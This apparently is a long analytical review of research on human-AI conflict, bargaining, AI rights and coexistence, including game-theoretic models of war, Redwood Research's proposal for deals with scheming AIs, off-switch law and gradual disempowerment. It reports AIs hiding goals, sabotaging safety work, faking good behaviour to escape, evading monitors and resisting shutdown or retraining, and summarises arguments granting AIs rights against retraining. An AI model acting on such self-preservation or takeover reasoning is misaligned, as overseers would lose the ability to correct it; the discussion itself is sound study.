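Parties of more comparable strength can go to war because they disagree about who would win. Suppose that war would destroy 20% of the resources, and that the AI puts its chance of victory at 70% while humans put the AI's chance at 30%. The AI expects war to leave it with 56% of the original resources (70% of the remaining 80%), so it will demand at least that much. Humans expect the same share for themselves, so they will offer at most 44%. No division satisfies both sides, even though each is acting sensibly given what it believes.

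The range disappears whenever the AI's estimate of its chances exceeds the humans' estimate of them by more than d/(1 − d). This threshold is 25 percentage points if war destroys 20% of the resources, but only about five points if it destroys 5%. So the less a war would destroy, the more closely the two sides have to agree on the AI's chances. If each side instead overrates its opponent, the range gets wider.

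Goldstein calls this an information failure and thinks it especially likely between humans and AI. Scores on multiple-choice tests don't measure an AI's chances of winning a war. Nobody has fought an AI, and the fighting might be over data and networks instead of territory. Developers can't read an AI's plans from its weights, and an AI that behaves predictably in tests may do something surprising outside them.

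These reasons make both sides uncertain, but two equally uncertain parties could still agree on the odds, so Goldstein adds reasons why they might disagree. An AI may analyse evidence differently from people. Many people may also assume that AI will always be a docile tool, and so be certain they would win. In the model, people who believe that would offer the AI no more than d. Finally, both sides gain by bluffing. An AI could prove its strength by explaining how it would attack, but then people would know which weaknesses to repair.

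War can break out even if both sides know the odds exactly. Suppose that humans and an AI compete for resources worth 1 in each of two periods, and that whoever wins a war in the first period takes both periods' resources, less the 20% that the war destroys. The AI's chance of victory is 10% now and will be 90% in the second period. If humans attack now, they can expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44. If they wait, the AI will fight in the second period unless it gets at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Humans can then get at most all of the first period's resources and 0.28 of the second's, or 1.28 in total, so they attack.

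Both sides would have preferred a deal in which the AI took only 20% in each period to an early war. The AI would have 0.4 in total instead of an expected 0.16, and humans would have 1.6. But nothing would hold the AI to such a small share in the second period. This is a commitment problem, like the one that makes it hard for the United States to reassure China. In the example, peace would be possible if the AI's chance of victory rose no higher than 70%.

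Goldstein gives three reasons to expect large shifts in power. AI improves steadily as developers use more data and computing power, it sometimes acquires new abilities suddenly, and it may increasingly improve itself. Goldstein worries most about the sudden jumps, because later work by Fearon found that rational parties can often reach a bargain when power shifts gradually. Countries have attacked to prevent shifts in power. In 1981, for example, Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons.

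Some concessions would themselves shift the balance of power. An AI that accepts an off switch becomes weaker in every later dispute, while letting it improve itself a little makes it a little stronger. Both issues are central to what humans and AI would dispute, and Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement.

His remaining cause of war is a lack of focal points, which are features that stand out to everyone and so help people coordinate without talking. The economist Thomas Schelling noticed that if several people must silently pick the same positive number to win a prize, they tend to pick 1. Enemies limit wars in a similar way, by stopping at a river or a border, or by not using nuclear weapons first.

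In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both keep a war limited and 0.1 if neither does. A side that fights without limits against a restrained opponent gets 0.3, and the opponent gets nothing. Restraint is the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is more likely than not to show restraint. Human enemies can often expect this because they have similar things to lose. An AI might have no cities or civilians that humans could spare in return for the AI sparing theirs, and its data centres might be inside human cities.

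This better explains why a war might escalate than why one would start. If both sides see the danger in time, the prospect of an unlimited war could even help prevent it, because the more destructive a war would be, the wider the range of bargains both sides would prefer to it.

Goldstein proposes remedies for each cause. To help the two sides agree about their odds of winning a war, he recommends better measurements of the abilities that matter in war, research into how AI systems work internally, and war games. To limit shifts in power, he would cap the growth of AI's abilities and restrict the use of AI to improve AI. To create focal points, he suggests separating military from civilian AIs, publishing "price lists" that match each human city to a computing cluster, and perhaps giving AI a territory such as Antarctica. He also hopes that a democratic AI state, or AIs with the vote in existing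 democracies, would be less likely to go to war, since democracies seldom fight one another.

Several of these ideas would conflict with each other. Ceding Antarctica to the AI would give both sides a clear border, but it would also give the AI a base and so shift power toward it. Goldstein suggests building AIs with very different designs so that they would struggle to act together, but then no AI could promise peace on behalf of the rest. The cap on abilities has the clearest support in his model, but it is also a form of containment, and it would be hard to get companies and governments to accept it.

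### Contracts and property for AI

Goldstein also proposes trade as a remedy, an idea he developed at length with the law professor Peter Salib. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that current law gives humans and AI good reasons to strike first. The company that built an AI owns it. If the AI's goals overlap with the company's by 40%, the company will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. Once replaced, the AI can't achieve its own goals, so it has a reason to resist, and its resistance gives people a stronger reason to shut it down.

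They describe the result as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off at peace. The payoffs below are illustrative.

| | AI leaves humans alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans leave AI alone** | 3 each | Humans 0, AI 5 |
| **Humans attack** | Humans 5, AI 0 | 1 each |

If the AI is peaceful, humans get a payoff of 5 by attacking and 3 by leaving it alone. If it attacks, they get 1 by fighting back and 0 by doing nothing. The AI faces the same payoffs, so both attack and each gets 1.

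Salib and Goldstein reject some of the obvious ways to prevent a war between humans and AI. Threatening to punish AIs that misbehave would add little, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. People could not credibly promise to respect a legal right not to be shut down as AI became more capable. Such a right also helps the AI only by making people worse off, so whether it would prevent a war depends on payoffs that nobody can measure well. And no court could enforce a contract in which humanity and AI promised not to destroy each other, because after a breach the victim would no longer exist to sue.

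Salib and Goldstein instead recommend a very large number of small contracts. People might give an AI computing power to use for its own purposes, and in return it might develop a cure for a deadly cancer. Each party values what it receives more than what it gives up, so every exchange leaves both better off. AIs would also need the right to own property and to sue people who wronged them, because contracts would be worthless otherwise. Corporations already have these rights without being conscious or sharing all of humanity's goals. Salib and Goldstein think political rights, such as the vote, are probably unnecessary for keeping the peace.

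If trade adds 3 to what each side gets from peace, mutual peace is worth 6 to each, while attacking a peaceful partner is still worth only 5. An AI that expects humans to keep the peace then does best by keeping it too. But an AI that expects an attack still does better to fight, which gets it 1, than to stay peaceful, which gets it 0. Mutual attack therefore remains an equilibrium, and trade alone doesn't guarantee that the two sides will choose peace. Small contracts may also help here. Breaking one does little damage, so each side can find out whether the other keeps its word without risking much.

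Trade would also give AIs something to lose. An AI with savings and plans would have a reason to avoid fines, so lawmakers could impose duties on it and expect some obedience. Salib and Goldstein regard this as the foundation for any wider law governing advanced AI.

Salib and Goldstein's argument depends on how much trade is worth to the AI. They expect the long-run returns from trade to be enormous, but an AI that seized everything would also have a long future to profit from it. Peace is better for the AI only if people keep supplying something that would take it more resources to produce after a victory than to get through trade. Salib and Goldstein think this could remain true for longer than many expect, even after AI surpasses people at most work.

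An AI could also use the computing power it earned to become more capable, and in Goldstein's own analysis, concessions of that kind are a cause of war. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge the worry that AIs would use their rights to gain power, but they expect that any effect the rights had on an AI's behaviour would be beneficial. That is easier to believe of an AI whose strength grows slowly than of one that might overtake humanity within a few years of its first contract.

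### Deals with AI that may be misaligned

Legal rights for AI would require new laws, but a company could offer an AI a deal today. The most detailed proposal is *Making deals with early schemers*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Schemers are misaligned AIs that hide their goals. The proposal defines them as "early" if they have at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future, either directly or through a successor they have shaped.

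The reason for choosing such AIs is that they should settle for little. Suppose an AI values complete control of the future at 100 and has a 1% chance of getting it. A takeover attempt is worth 1 to it. If it thinks there is an even chance that people will keep their side of a deal, it should accept any offer worth more than 2. An AI with a 40% chance of success would want more than 80. An AI with modest wants would accept less in either case. For instance, one that cared only about its own comfort might gain little from controlling the whole future instead of a small part of it.

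An early schemer also has poor alternatives to a deal. More capable models will soon replace it, so it would have to rely on one of them taking over and then serving its goals. The successor might have quite different goals, particularly if the developer changed the training data between models. The early AI could try to influence the successor's training, as Claude did on a small scale when it gave false labels to protect future models' conduct. But it would have to do this in secret, and its own developers had failed at the same task. It can negotiate openly with people now, but not with a successor that doesn't exist yet.

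In return for payment, the developer would ask the AI to do things like these:

- show how it is misaligned, for example by demonstrating that it can reason without revealing what it is thinking
- stop sabotaging safety research and the training of later models
- report security flaws, and any signals that AIs use to cooperate secretly
- give honest advice and research ideas
- refrain from trying to take over the company.

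The payment would usually be a donation to a foundation, set aside for the AI's interests. The AI and the foundation's trustees would decide how to spend it, so long as the spending did no harm. They might give it to a cause the AI favoured, buy computing time for the AI to think about its values, or invest it for later. Redwood Research expects the foundation to hold most of the money in escrow until people have better tools for judging whether the AI kept its word.

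The AI has good reasons to doubt that it will be paid. It can't sue, because it isn't a legal person. The developer gets what it wants as soon as the AI confesses, but the AI has to wait for its payment. The developer can also keep a record of the negotiation, while the AI will forget the negotiation by default. The foundation solves part of this problem, because the AI would rely more on the trustees than on the company. Redwood Research also recommends paying immediately whenever a result is easy to check, so that later AIs can read in their training data that people have kept such promises. A company can offer more to make up for the AI's doubts, but an implausibly large offer looks like a trick.

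People have less need to trust the AI, at least where they can check what it does. They can test whether a security flaw is real. Verifying that an AI has stopped sabotaging research is much harder, which is the main reason for delaying payment. If the AI expects to be paid only in a future that humans still control, it has a reason to help bring that future about.

Developers have damaged their credibility with AI because they often test models by lying to them. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* compares the problem to the boy who cried wolf. A model that has read about staged shutdowns and invented emails has good reason to treat a generous offer as another test. Lukas Finnveden of Redwood Research and two colleagues at another organisation have proposed that laboratories attach a special "honest" label to real situations, including real offers, and compensate AIs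 they deceive in safety tests. Developers could then keep running the tests, but the label would be worthless once anyone used it in a lie.

At least one deal with an AI has involved a real payment. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it didn't want to do, and in one version they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Claude accepted the deal more than 75% of the time, and they paid the $4,000. But the money changed its behaviour no more than an offer to take its objections to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on the welfare of its models. The experiment therefore shows that an offer can change a model's behaviour, but not that payment has an effect.

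It is also unclear who the other party would be. A promise made in one conversation may have no effect on the same model in another. Redwood Research suggests training the model on documents about the deal, but concedes that a model might agree to terms it was unable to keep. The tests of current models found no settled pursuit of survival or power across unrelated tasks, so there may not yet be a consistent schemer to bargain with. Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at Redwood, told Transformer that AIs only have to act as though they can make deals, whatever they do or don't feel.

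A badly designed offer could encourage scheming. If a company paid $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming, an AI could scheme, keep the evidence and sell it. Salib worried instead that confessing may be a bad deal for the AI, because the developer may then modify it or decide not to release it. The payment has to compensate the AI for that loss without making misconduct profitable for later AIs.

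### Rights that leave the off switch in place

Opponents of AI rights fear that a court would one day stop people from turning off a dangerous machine. They include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the physicist Max Tegmark and Mustafa Suleyman, who wants containment to come first. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) reply that American law could recognise some AIs as persons and still require each of them to have an off switch.

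They distinguish a kill switch, which destroys the system, from an off switch, which suspends it while preserving its weights and current state so that someone can restart it later. In their view, an AI person's most important right would be the right to continue existing. Suspension doesn't violate that right, because the AI loses only its liberty, which the law already lets governments restrict to protect the public. Courts allow quarantine, pretrial detention, and the confinement of people whose mental illness makes them dangerous. A suspended AI would also lose less than a detained person, since it would neither suffer nor age.

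*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), an earlier paper that Alexander and Simon wrote with Frédéric Pinard, had made a brief version of this point. The new paper adds a procedure:

1. A trusted AI that isn't itself a person watches for signs of danger and can suspend an AI person at once.
2. A board of humans and AIs reviews the case, and an agent whom the suspended AI chose in advance speaks for it.
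3. The board either restarts the AI or keeps it suspended, and the AI's agent can appeal.
4. The government must justify the suspension again at regular intervals, because a suspension that never ended would amount to deletion.

The practical argument for these rights is that they should make an AI less inclined to resist. An AI that expects people to revive it loses less by accepting shutdown, so it has less to gain from a fight. In Saklakov's model, shutdown is permanent, so adding a reliable promise of revival would make cooperation worth more. Such promises needn't be ruinously expensive. Anthropic has already committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists.

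The value of the promise depends on what the AI wants. An AI that cares about its own survival might accept a long suspension. But for one that wants to change the world, a 30-year suspension could be nearly as bad as deletion, because the AI would lose whatever it could have done in that time, and people might make its goal impossible before it resumed.

Alexander and Simon also suggest restricting personhood to AIs that can keep promises and are reliably inclined to act morally, and they don't think any current system qualifies. AIs that could not be aligned would probably have no such rights, so the law would not protect them from being shut down, though they would presumably resist. This answers the legal objection of Bengio and the others fairly well. But it means the rights would mostly go to AIs that are already disposed to cooperate, while the most dangerous ones would have no promise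 of revival and no reason to submit to shutdown.

Alexander and Simon point out that the kind of corporate rights Salib and Goldstein propose raise less of a legal problem, because a government can dissolve a corporation. That power is convenient for people but makes the rights less reassuring to an AI, since property is of little use to an owner that someone else may lawfully abolish.

### A social contract

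The philosopher Maria Sekatskaya goes much further in *Against Coercion* (2026). She argues that containing superintelligence is bound to fail because nobody can anticipate a faster, more intelligent opponent forever, and that an AI threatened with deletion or retraining would learn to fake good behaviour until it could escape. She thinks a permanent worldwide ban would be safest, but sees almost no chance that countries would agree to one. She therefore proposes a "Synthetic Social Contract", under which humans and AIs both have rights and obligations.

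The contract would give AIs at least two basic rights. Deleting an AI would be a crime, and each AI would own its weights and the computing resources it needs to exist. In return, AIs would pay taxes and be legally responsible for their actions. Sekatskaya wants to extend the rights gradually, as each side shows that the other can trust it.

An AI might accept these terms and then quietly prepare to take over, but Sekatskaya gives several reasons why it might not. It could come to regard concern for humans as part of its identity and choose to keep that concern, as a parent would refuse a pill that removed all feeling for their children. There would probably be many AIs, each with an interest in stopping any other from seizing everything. Because they would have learned from human culture, they might also have varied goals, some of which people share. A war would also endanger the power stations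 and chip factories that the AIs depended on.

The last reason is the strongest while the dependence lasts, but she accepts that AI might eventually automate all such work. The argument about rival AIs holds only if their fear of one another outweighs what they would gain by combining against humans. Vaid's agents readily copied each other's cheating, but they had nothing to fear from one another.

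Her contract is also hard to combine with the off switch. She thinks AIs must have a right against any outside interference they haven't agreed to, including interruption and retraining by developers. That right would take away the main tools people have for correcting a misaligned AI, and the loss would be permanent if the AI later became too strong for people to change the terms. A gradual start reduces this danger but doesn't remove it, since a patient AI could wait it out.

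Sekatskaya admits that the contract can't guarantee peace, but calls the alternative, permanent control, "a guaranteed failure". She has a good argument that control over a far superior intelligence couldn't last forever, but it doesn't show that control must fail with the AI of the next few years. Developers could use that time to improve alignment or to find out whether such a contract would work.

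### Peace on poor terms

Even a bargain that both sides kept could leave people much worse off than they are now. The model compares a settlement only with war. If the AI has a 90% chance of winning and war would destroy 5% of the resources, it would be rational for humans, under that threat, to accept as little as 9.5% of everything, although they control nearly all of it today.

A small share might still be comfortable if AI made the world much richer. The total would have to grow about tenfold for 9.5% of it to equal what people have today, and about sevenfold for 14.5%. Some economists and AI developers expect growth on that scale, but it would be easier to achieve in medicine or software than in things with a fixed supply, such as land. Farming uses about a third of the world's land, so people confined to a tenth of the world's land would have to grow food far more efficiently or go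 hungry.

A settlement for humanity as a whole also leaves open how people would divide the human share. A few governments or companies might negotiate the terms and keep most of it for themselves. Nobody has the authority to make promises for all of humanity, and the AI would know this. A company can pledge its own money to a foundation, but it can't pledge a tenth of the world's resources or guarantee that a rival laboratory won't attack.

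So the possibility of a deal is a poor reason to build misaligned AI. Alexander and Simon present their proposal as a plan B, in case a ban on such systems fails or never happens. Bargaining is more useful as a fallback, because it doesn't require anyone to have solved alignment.

Bargaining also works better alongside containment than in place of it. If war would destroy 20% of the resources, barriers that lower the AI's chance of victory from 50% to 10% raise the humans' share of a settlement from 40–60% to 72–92%. An honest offer, in turn, gives a confined AI a better option than trying to escape. But people who feel safe behind the barriers may see no need to offer anything, and by the time they do, the AI may demand more.

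## Coexistence once AI no longer needs humans

A deal protects humans only while they have leverage, meaning they can withhold something the AI needs or make a fight damaging for it. Some writers expect humans to keep enough leverage for a decent life, even if AI is better than humans at everything.

Ecology gives this hope some support. Ethiopian wolves hunt rodents among herds of gelada monkeys and leave the young monkeys alone, although these would be easy prey. People could wipe out honeybees, but they build hives for them because bees make honey and pollinate crops. Such a partnership can last as long as the stronger side gains more from it than from an attack, even if that side isn't kind.

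Economists make a similar argument about trade. Someone has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less than others do by performing it. Suppose an AI can produce either 100 kilograms of zinc or 1,000 units of research in an hour, while a person can produce one of either. The AI is far better at both, but it gives up ten units of research for each kilogram of zinc it produces, while the person gives up only one. If the AI trades five units of research for each kilogram of the person's zinc, both end up with more than they could produce alone. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* applies this reasoning to radiologists, who could keep the cases that need judgement because the computing power those cases would use could diagnose thousands of other scans.

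### What might restrain a superintelligence

Trade works only if both sides respect property, and a superintelligence might take what it wanted. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) asks what could restrain a superintelligence that gave no weight to human welfare. In his example, the AI wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. He works through four situations, each meant to be worse for people than the one before.

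At first, governments can still punish the AI, and it will buy its zinc honestly if it expects punishment. People will punish a theft only if it costs them more than punishing it would. If punishing a theft costs them 20, they will punish one that costs them 50 but not one that costs them 10, so the AI will commit the smaller theft. Thompson compares this to the crime that societies tolerate because perfect enforcement would be too expensive.

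Next, suppose the AI is too strong to punish, but it has equally strong rivals and people can move between the AIs' territories. If it took everything, people would leave for good and it would lose their future output. It may do better to take only part of what they produce and leave them enough to make staying worthwhile.

If one AI dominates the world, people have nowhere to go. Thompson turns here to the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a secure hold on a country has a stake in its prosperity. Let S be what the AI gets by seizing everything in the first period, and s the smaller amount it can take in each later period, when people have less reason to produce. Let T be what it could collect every period as a tax. As before, a more patient AI has a higher discount factor, here written δ. Taxing for ever is worth T/(1 − δ), and seizing is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Multiplying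 both by 1 − δ and rearranging shows that the AI does at least as well by taxing if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

With S = 100, T = 30 and s = 10, δ must be at least 0.78 for taxing to be worth as much as seizing. An AI with δ = 0.9 values taxing at 300 and seizing at 190, so it taxes. One with δ = 0.5 values them at 60 and 110, so it seizes. The same condition determines whether an AI with rivals will skim.

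Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. That may be true of an AI already in charge, but one that expected its developer to replace it within a year would have little reason to wait.

An AI's patience gives people only limited protection, much as a farmer keeps a cow alive while it still gives plenty of milk. Thompson accepts that his reasoning also applies to slavery. He argues that a patient owner would give its human slaves food, healthcare and education if these increased what it could extract from them over time.

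In Thompson's last situation, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People can respond by producing just enough to live on, which leaves almost nothing to steal. To get more, the AI has to pay in advance. Thompson takes this idea from Peter Leeson's study of trade with bandits in precolonial Africa. The AI will pay if it is patient enough to value the delayed goods at least as much as ignoring people. If the goods are worth 50 on delivery and ignoring people is worth 40, its discount factor for the delay must be at least 0.8.

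Thompson calls this the bleakest case, but his payoffs suggest it isn't. When the AI pays in advance, people do as well as they would from honest trade, and better than under taxation. This result depends on his assumption that the AI can steal zinc but can't force anyone to mine it.

He concludes that the worst outcome requires three things at once: people can't punish the AI, they can't escape it, and it is impatient.

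### When human output stops being worth having

Another condition, at least as important, is that people keep producing something the AI couldn't get more cheaply without them. Thompson defends this assumption in a footnote by appealing to comparative advantage.

Suppose the AI could run the mines itself after seizing them, and so got s = 40 in each later period instead of 10. It would then tax only if 60δ ≥ 70, which is impossible because δ can't exceed 1. The AI would seize everything however patient it was, and the more patient it was, the more it would gain by seizing rather than taxing. With δ = 0.9, seizing would be worth 460 and taxing still 300.

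Comparative advantage doesn't rule this out. In the zinc example, suppose the land and energy needed to support a person for an hour could instead run the AI for an extra minute. The AI could produce 1.7 kilograms of zinc in that minute, while the person produces one kilogram in the whole hour. The AI would gain more by taking the land and energy than by trading with the person. Tractors displaced farm horses for a similar reason.

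A commenter in *Comparative advantage and AI*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, points out that the theorem of comparative advantage only compares trading with being left alone. It shows that both parties can do at least as well by trading, but it doesn't rule out that one could do even better by killing the other and taking their property. Econlib adds that the theorem doesn't show how the two sides would divide the gains.

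In *We Don't Trade With Ants*, Katja Grace (2023) of AI Impacts responds to sceptics who cite ants to dismiss the idea of trade with a superintelligence. She thinks humans don't trade with ants because ants can't understand an offer or keep a promise. Humans and AI, however, can talk to each other. Ants could do plenty of useful work, such as clearing pipes or digging tunnels for cables. Grace estimates that a million ants eat about $3 worth of sugar a day, and guesses that they could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5, probably less than a human cleaner would charge. People would also gladly put out a plate of honey if the ants in their kitchen agreed to leave.

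This is a good reply to the view that a large gap in power is enough to end trade. It doesn't show that trade would last, and Grace doesn't claim that it does. Ants can do things that people can't, but AI may eventually do everything that people can. Humans would then be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to humans. She expects people to remain useful for some niche tasks for a while, and points out that even an unskilled creature can offer to move out of the way. Humans who did so would spare the AI a fight, but they would give up their land.

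### How much independence ends the exchange

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), the philosopher Aydin Mohseni works out when exchange would stop protecting people. He compares a settlement with life before AI, rather than with war as Goldstein's bargaining model does, because people who hope for mutualism hope to be better off than they would be without AI.

Humans get a share x of a stock of resources worth 1, and the AI gets the rest. The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its full output it could produce without human help, so at θ = 1 it doesn't need humans at all. The share x_h would keep humans exactly as well off as they were before AI. It is less than 1 because AI makes humans' resources more productive. If AI makes them five times as productive, x_h = 0.2.

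Let κ be the AI's capability, meaning how much it achieves towards its goal with each unit of resources. If it keeps everything and loses human help, it achieves κθ. If it leaves humans a share x and they cooperate, it achieves κ(1 − x). An AI that doesn't care about humans will therefore concede x only if 1 − x is greater than θ. Humans need more than x_h to be better off than before. Both sides can gain only if

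θ < 1 − x_h

This assumes that x_h is also enough to sustain human workers and infrastructure. If it isn't, the larger share they need replaces x_h.

If people need 20% of the resources to stay as well off as before (x_h = 0.2), exchange alone can't keep them there once θ reaches 0.8. The AI would concede up to 30% of the resources at θ = 0.7, but at most 10%, half of what people need, at θ = 0.9. This condition doesn't depend on the AI's capability, so an extremely capable AI could still be a good partner if it depended on people for its chips and electricity. Mohseni therefore recommends tracking that dependence as closely as capability.

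Exchange can leave people worse off earlier than this. Even when a deal that suits both sides exists, they may not reach it, because an AI with most of the bargaining power need only offer people slightly more than they would have if bargaining failed. That could be much less than they had before AI. Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of assumptions and found that a mutually beneficial share existed in 62% of them, but bargaining with an uncaring AI produced such a share in only 37%. These figures depend on the ranges he chose for his assumptions and aren't probabilities.

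Competition among AIs helps people in Thompson's second situation, but it would not solve the problem here. Rival AIs bidding for human partners would raise the human share only to 1 − θ, because an AI that offered more would do better on its own.

Even if the AI didn't need people, they could keep leverage by being able to inflict damage. Suppose they could destroy 30 units of the AI's output. If the AI could produce 100 units with all the resources, they could threaten 30% of its output and insist on the 20% they need. If it could produce 1,000 units, the same threat would cover only 3%. Mohseni doesn't count even the successful threat as mutualism, because the AI would be better off if humans didn't exist.

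He also answers two optimists about work. The economics writer Noah Smith argues that people could keep well-paid jobs because the total amount of AI is limited. Smith makes an exception if energy can be turned into more computing power, because it might then be profitable to starve humans in order to make more AI. Altman suggests that people's care for other people gives them a lasting advantage over AI. That could preserve jobs in which customers want a human, but those customers would mostly be other humans, who would need a source of income themselves.

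### How much the AI would have to care

Once θ reaches 1, only care or fear would lead an AI to leave people the share they need. Mohseni sets fear aside and asks how much care is enough. He gives the AI an alignment α, which is the weight it puts on human welfare, and 1 − α is the weight it puts on its own goal. Leaving people x_h costs it κx_h of its own goal and produces human welfare of b_H, the level people had before AI. On his scale, b_H is 0.632. The AI will consider this worthwhile only if αb_H exceeds (1 − α)κx_h, so its alignment must be at least

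κx_h/(κx_h + b_H)

This minimum applies however the two sides bargain. The requirement is higher if the AI has nearly all the bargaining power. With x_h = 0.2:

| AI's capability κ | Minimum alignment | Alignment needed if the AI has nearly all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |

The trend matters more than the individual numbers, which depend on the units for measuring welfare and goals, so an alignment of 0.97 has no meaning outside the model. At κ = 10, the AI must weigh human welfare about three times as heavily as its own goal, and at κ = 100, about 32 times. An AI that cared moderately for people might treat them well while it was weak and neglect them once it could do much more with their land.

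The trend depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. As the AI becomes more capable, an extra unit of resources must become ever more valuable to it, relative to the unit's value to people who have just enough to match their old standard of living. An AI that wanted only a million paperclips would not fit this premise. When Mohseni repeated his calculations with goals whose value didn't grow with capability, no combination required an alignment of 0.9 or more.

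The premise can also fail because satisfying people comes to take fewer resources. If κ rises from 10 to 100 while the resources humans hold become 50 times as productive instead of five, x_h falls to 0.02 and the minimum stays at 0.76. Mohseni replies that people will always need some land, food and energy, while pursuing an open-ended goal can use any amount.

Expansion into space wouldn't guarantee that an AI would leave Earth alone either. An AI with a million planets would still want Earth as much as ever if it valued each planet as highly as its first, even though giving up Earth would lose it only a tiny fraction of its resources. If extra planets mattered less and less to it, caring about people only a little would be enough for it to spare Earth. Nobody knows which kind of goal training would produce, so this is the least certain part of Mohseni's argument.

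His result on selection doesn't depend on that premise. Suppose there are many variants of AI, and those that keep more resources spread faster. An aligned variant leaves people 20% of its resources, and a misaligned one leaves them nothing. If monitors catch half of the misaligned variants and confiscate half of their resources, a misaligned variant loses 25% on average, which is more than an aligned one gives away, so the aligned variants spread. If the monitors catch only 30%, the average loss falls to 15% and the misaligned variants take over.

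Confiscation here means any penalty, including a developer retiring a model or a customer dropping it. The breeding that Boudry and Friederich describe therefore counts as confiscation, provided the breeders can recognise misaligned AI. Recognising it could become harder. Mohseni shows that if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, even an aligned AI could have a reason to hide its abilities.

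Using AIs as the monitors creates a tipping point. If detection falls as more of the monitors are misaligned, then with the original figures the aligned variants win only if fewer than a fifth of all variants are misaligned. Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch. He also finds that one well-aligned AI would not be enough to protect people, because its generosity would leave it with a shrinking share of the total.

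### Mitochondria and domesticated animals

Some very unequal partnerships in biology have lasted an extremely long time, and they seem to be a counterexample to Mohseni. Nearly all complex cells contain mitochondria, which supply most of their energy and descend from bacteria that once lived independently. Mohseni answers that cells keep mitochondria because they still need them. *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism, acquired another way to do their essential work and then lost its mitochondria altogether.

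The partnership between mitochondria and their host cells is also unequal. Most of the mitochondria's genes moved to the cell's nucleus long ago, which gave the cell control over the mitochondria. People similarly control the breeding of domesticated animals, many of which they keep for company rather than work. Mohseni argues that if AI and humans had a lasting relationship of this kind, humans would be the domesticated partner and would live on the AI's terms.

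Mohseni claims that people with nothing left to exchange would depend on the AI's care. This is a reply to people who hope for a partnership, but it doesn't rule out a comfortable life, since some dogs live very well. The dog example still supports the claim, because an owner who keeps a dog for company is fond of dogs, and the dog's comfort depends on that fondness.

### Whether AI would leave people alone

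AI would not necessarily attack humans once it stopped trading with them. In *Consider granting AIs freedom* and the discussion below it, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett (2024) argues that as people lose influence, harming them becomes easier but also "less important". Few people today see hunter-gatherers as an obstacle to their plans, but if hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments, anyone who disagreed with their policies would have a reason to oppose them.

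Barnett recognises that people harm wild animals without seeing them as a threat, but he gives three reasons to expect AIs to treat humans better. Humans can negotiate and keep agreements. AIs might adopt a norm against harming weaker agents, because each of them could later be weaker than a newer AI. And people might enhance themselves enough to keep a place in the AIs' society. He thinks even a rather bad outcome would probably include something like a comfortable retirement for humans.

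Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who replied to him, doubts that such norms would hold. He argues that human norms are stable because nearly everyone cares about doing what the people they respect would approve of, and almost everyone will help to shame the few who don't. AIs without this motive would follow a rule only when someone could enforce it. Byrnes also points out that the AIs could all gain by agreeing to take what humans own. As people became less able to resist, the AIs could eventually offer them nothing better than a painless death.

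Barnett is right that people would have less to fear from an AI that saw them as rivals, but his analogy suggests they could still lose their property. Farmers and governments took most of hunter-gatherers' land, usually because they wanted it and not because its inhabitants stood in the way of some larger plan. Mohseni agrees that people would keep what they had if the AI could get everything it wanted elsewhere. But an AI could leave people worse off without violence, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials.

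Laws might protect people's savings. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that a law everyone accepts matters more than shared values, and that humans could live on income from what they own. Mohseni replies that someone must enforce the law after people have lost the power to do so. If the enforcer is another AI, that protection depends on how much the AI cares about people, or on limits developers have built into it.

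### Losing influence without an attack

People could also lose control of their future without any AI seizing power or even wanting it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe that economies, governments and cultures have always needed people, and have served them reasonably well partly for that reason. For more than a century, about 60% of US GDP has gone to pay for labour. Businesses cater to ordinary people because these people have money to spend, and most have it because somebody needs their work.

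Governments also need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of a government that lived on taxes from AI companies. Culture has a similar safeguard, since an ideology that destroyed its followers would die out with them, but AIs could keep such an ideology going without human followers.

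Every AI in this scenario could be doing what its owner asked. Competition leads companies and governments to hand over more and more decisions to AI, as Hendrycks also expects. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual AIs isn't enough, and that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing this outcome.

People might hardly notice their loss of economic influence at first. If the economy grew tenfold while labour's share fell from 60% to 6%, workers as a group would still earn as much as before. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, as opposed to absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to afford food and energy even though the economy looks rich. Barnett compares the relative kind to immigration, which can reduce the influence of a country's existing citizens and still make them better off. But those citizens usually keep enough power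 to defend their gains.

Taxing AI and paying everybody an income would help with poverty, but people would depend on a state that no longer needed them. Some people would also keep their leverage much longer than others. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls the computing that the AI needs. Even if the AI doesn't care about this group at all, the group stays better off than before AI until θ reaches about 0.92. Everyone else already needs an alignment of 0.81 when θ is 0.5. The groups differ because he assumes that the majority has less bargaining power and would lose more in a conflict.

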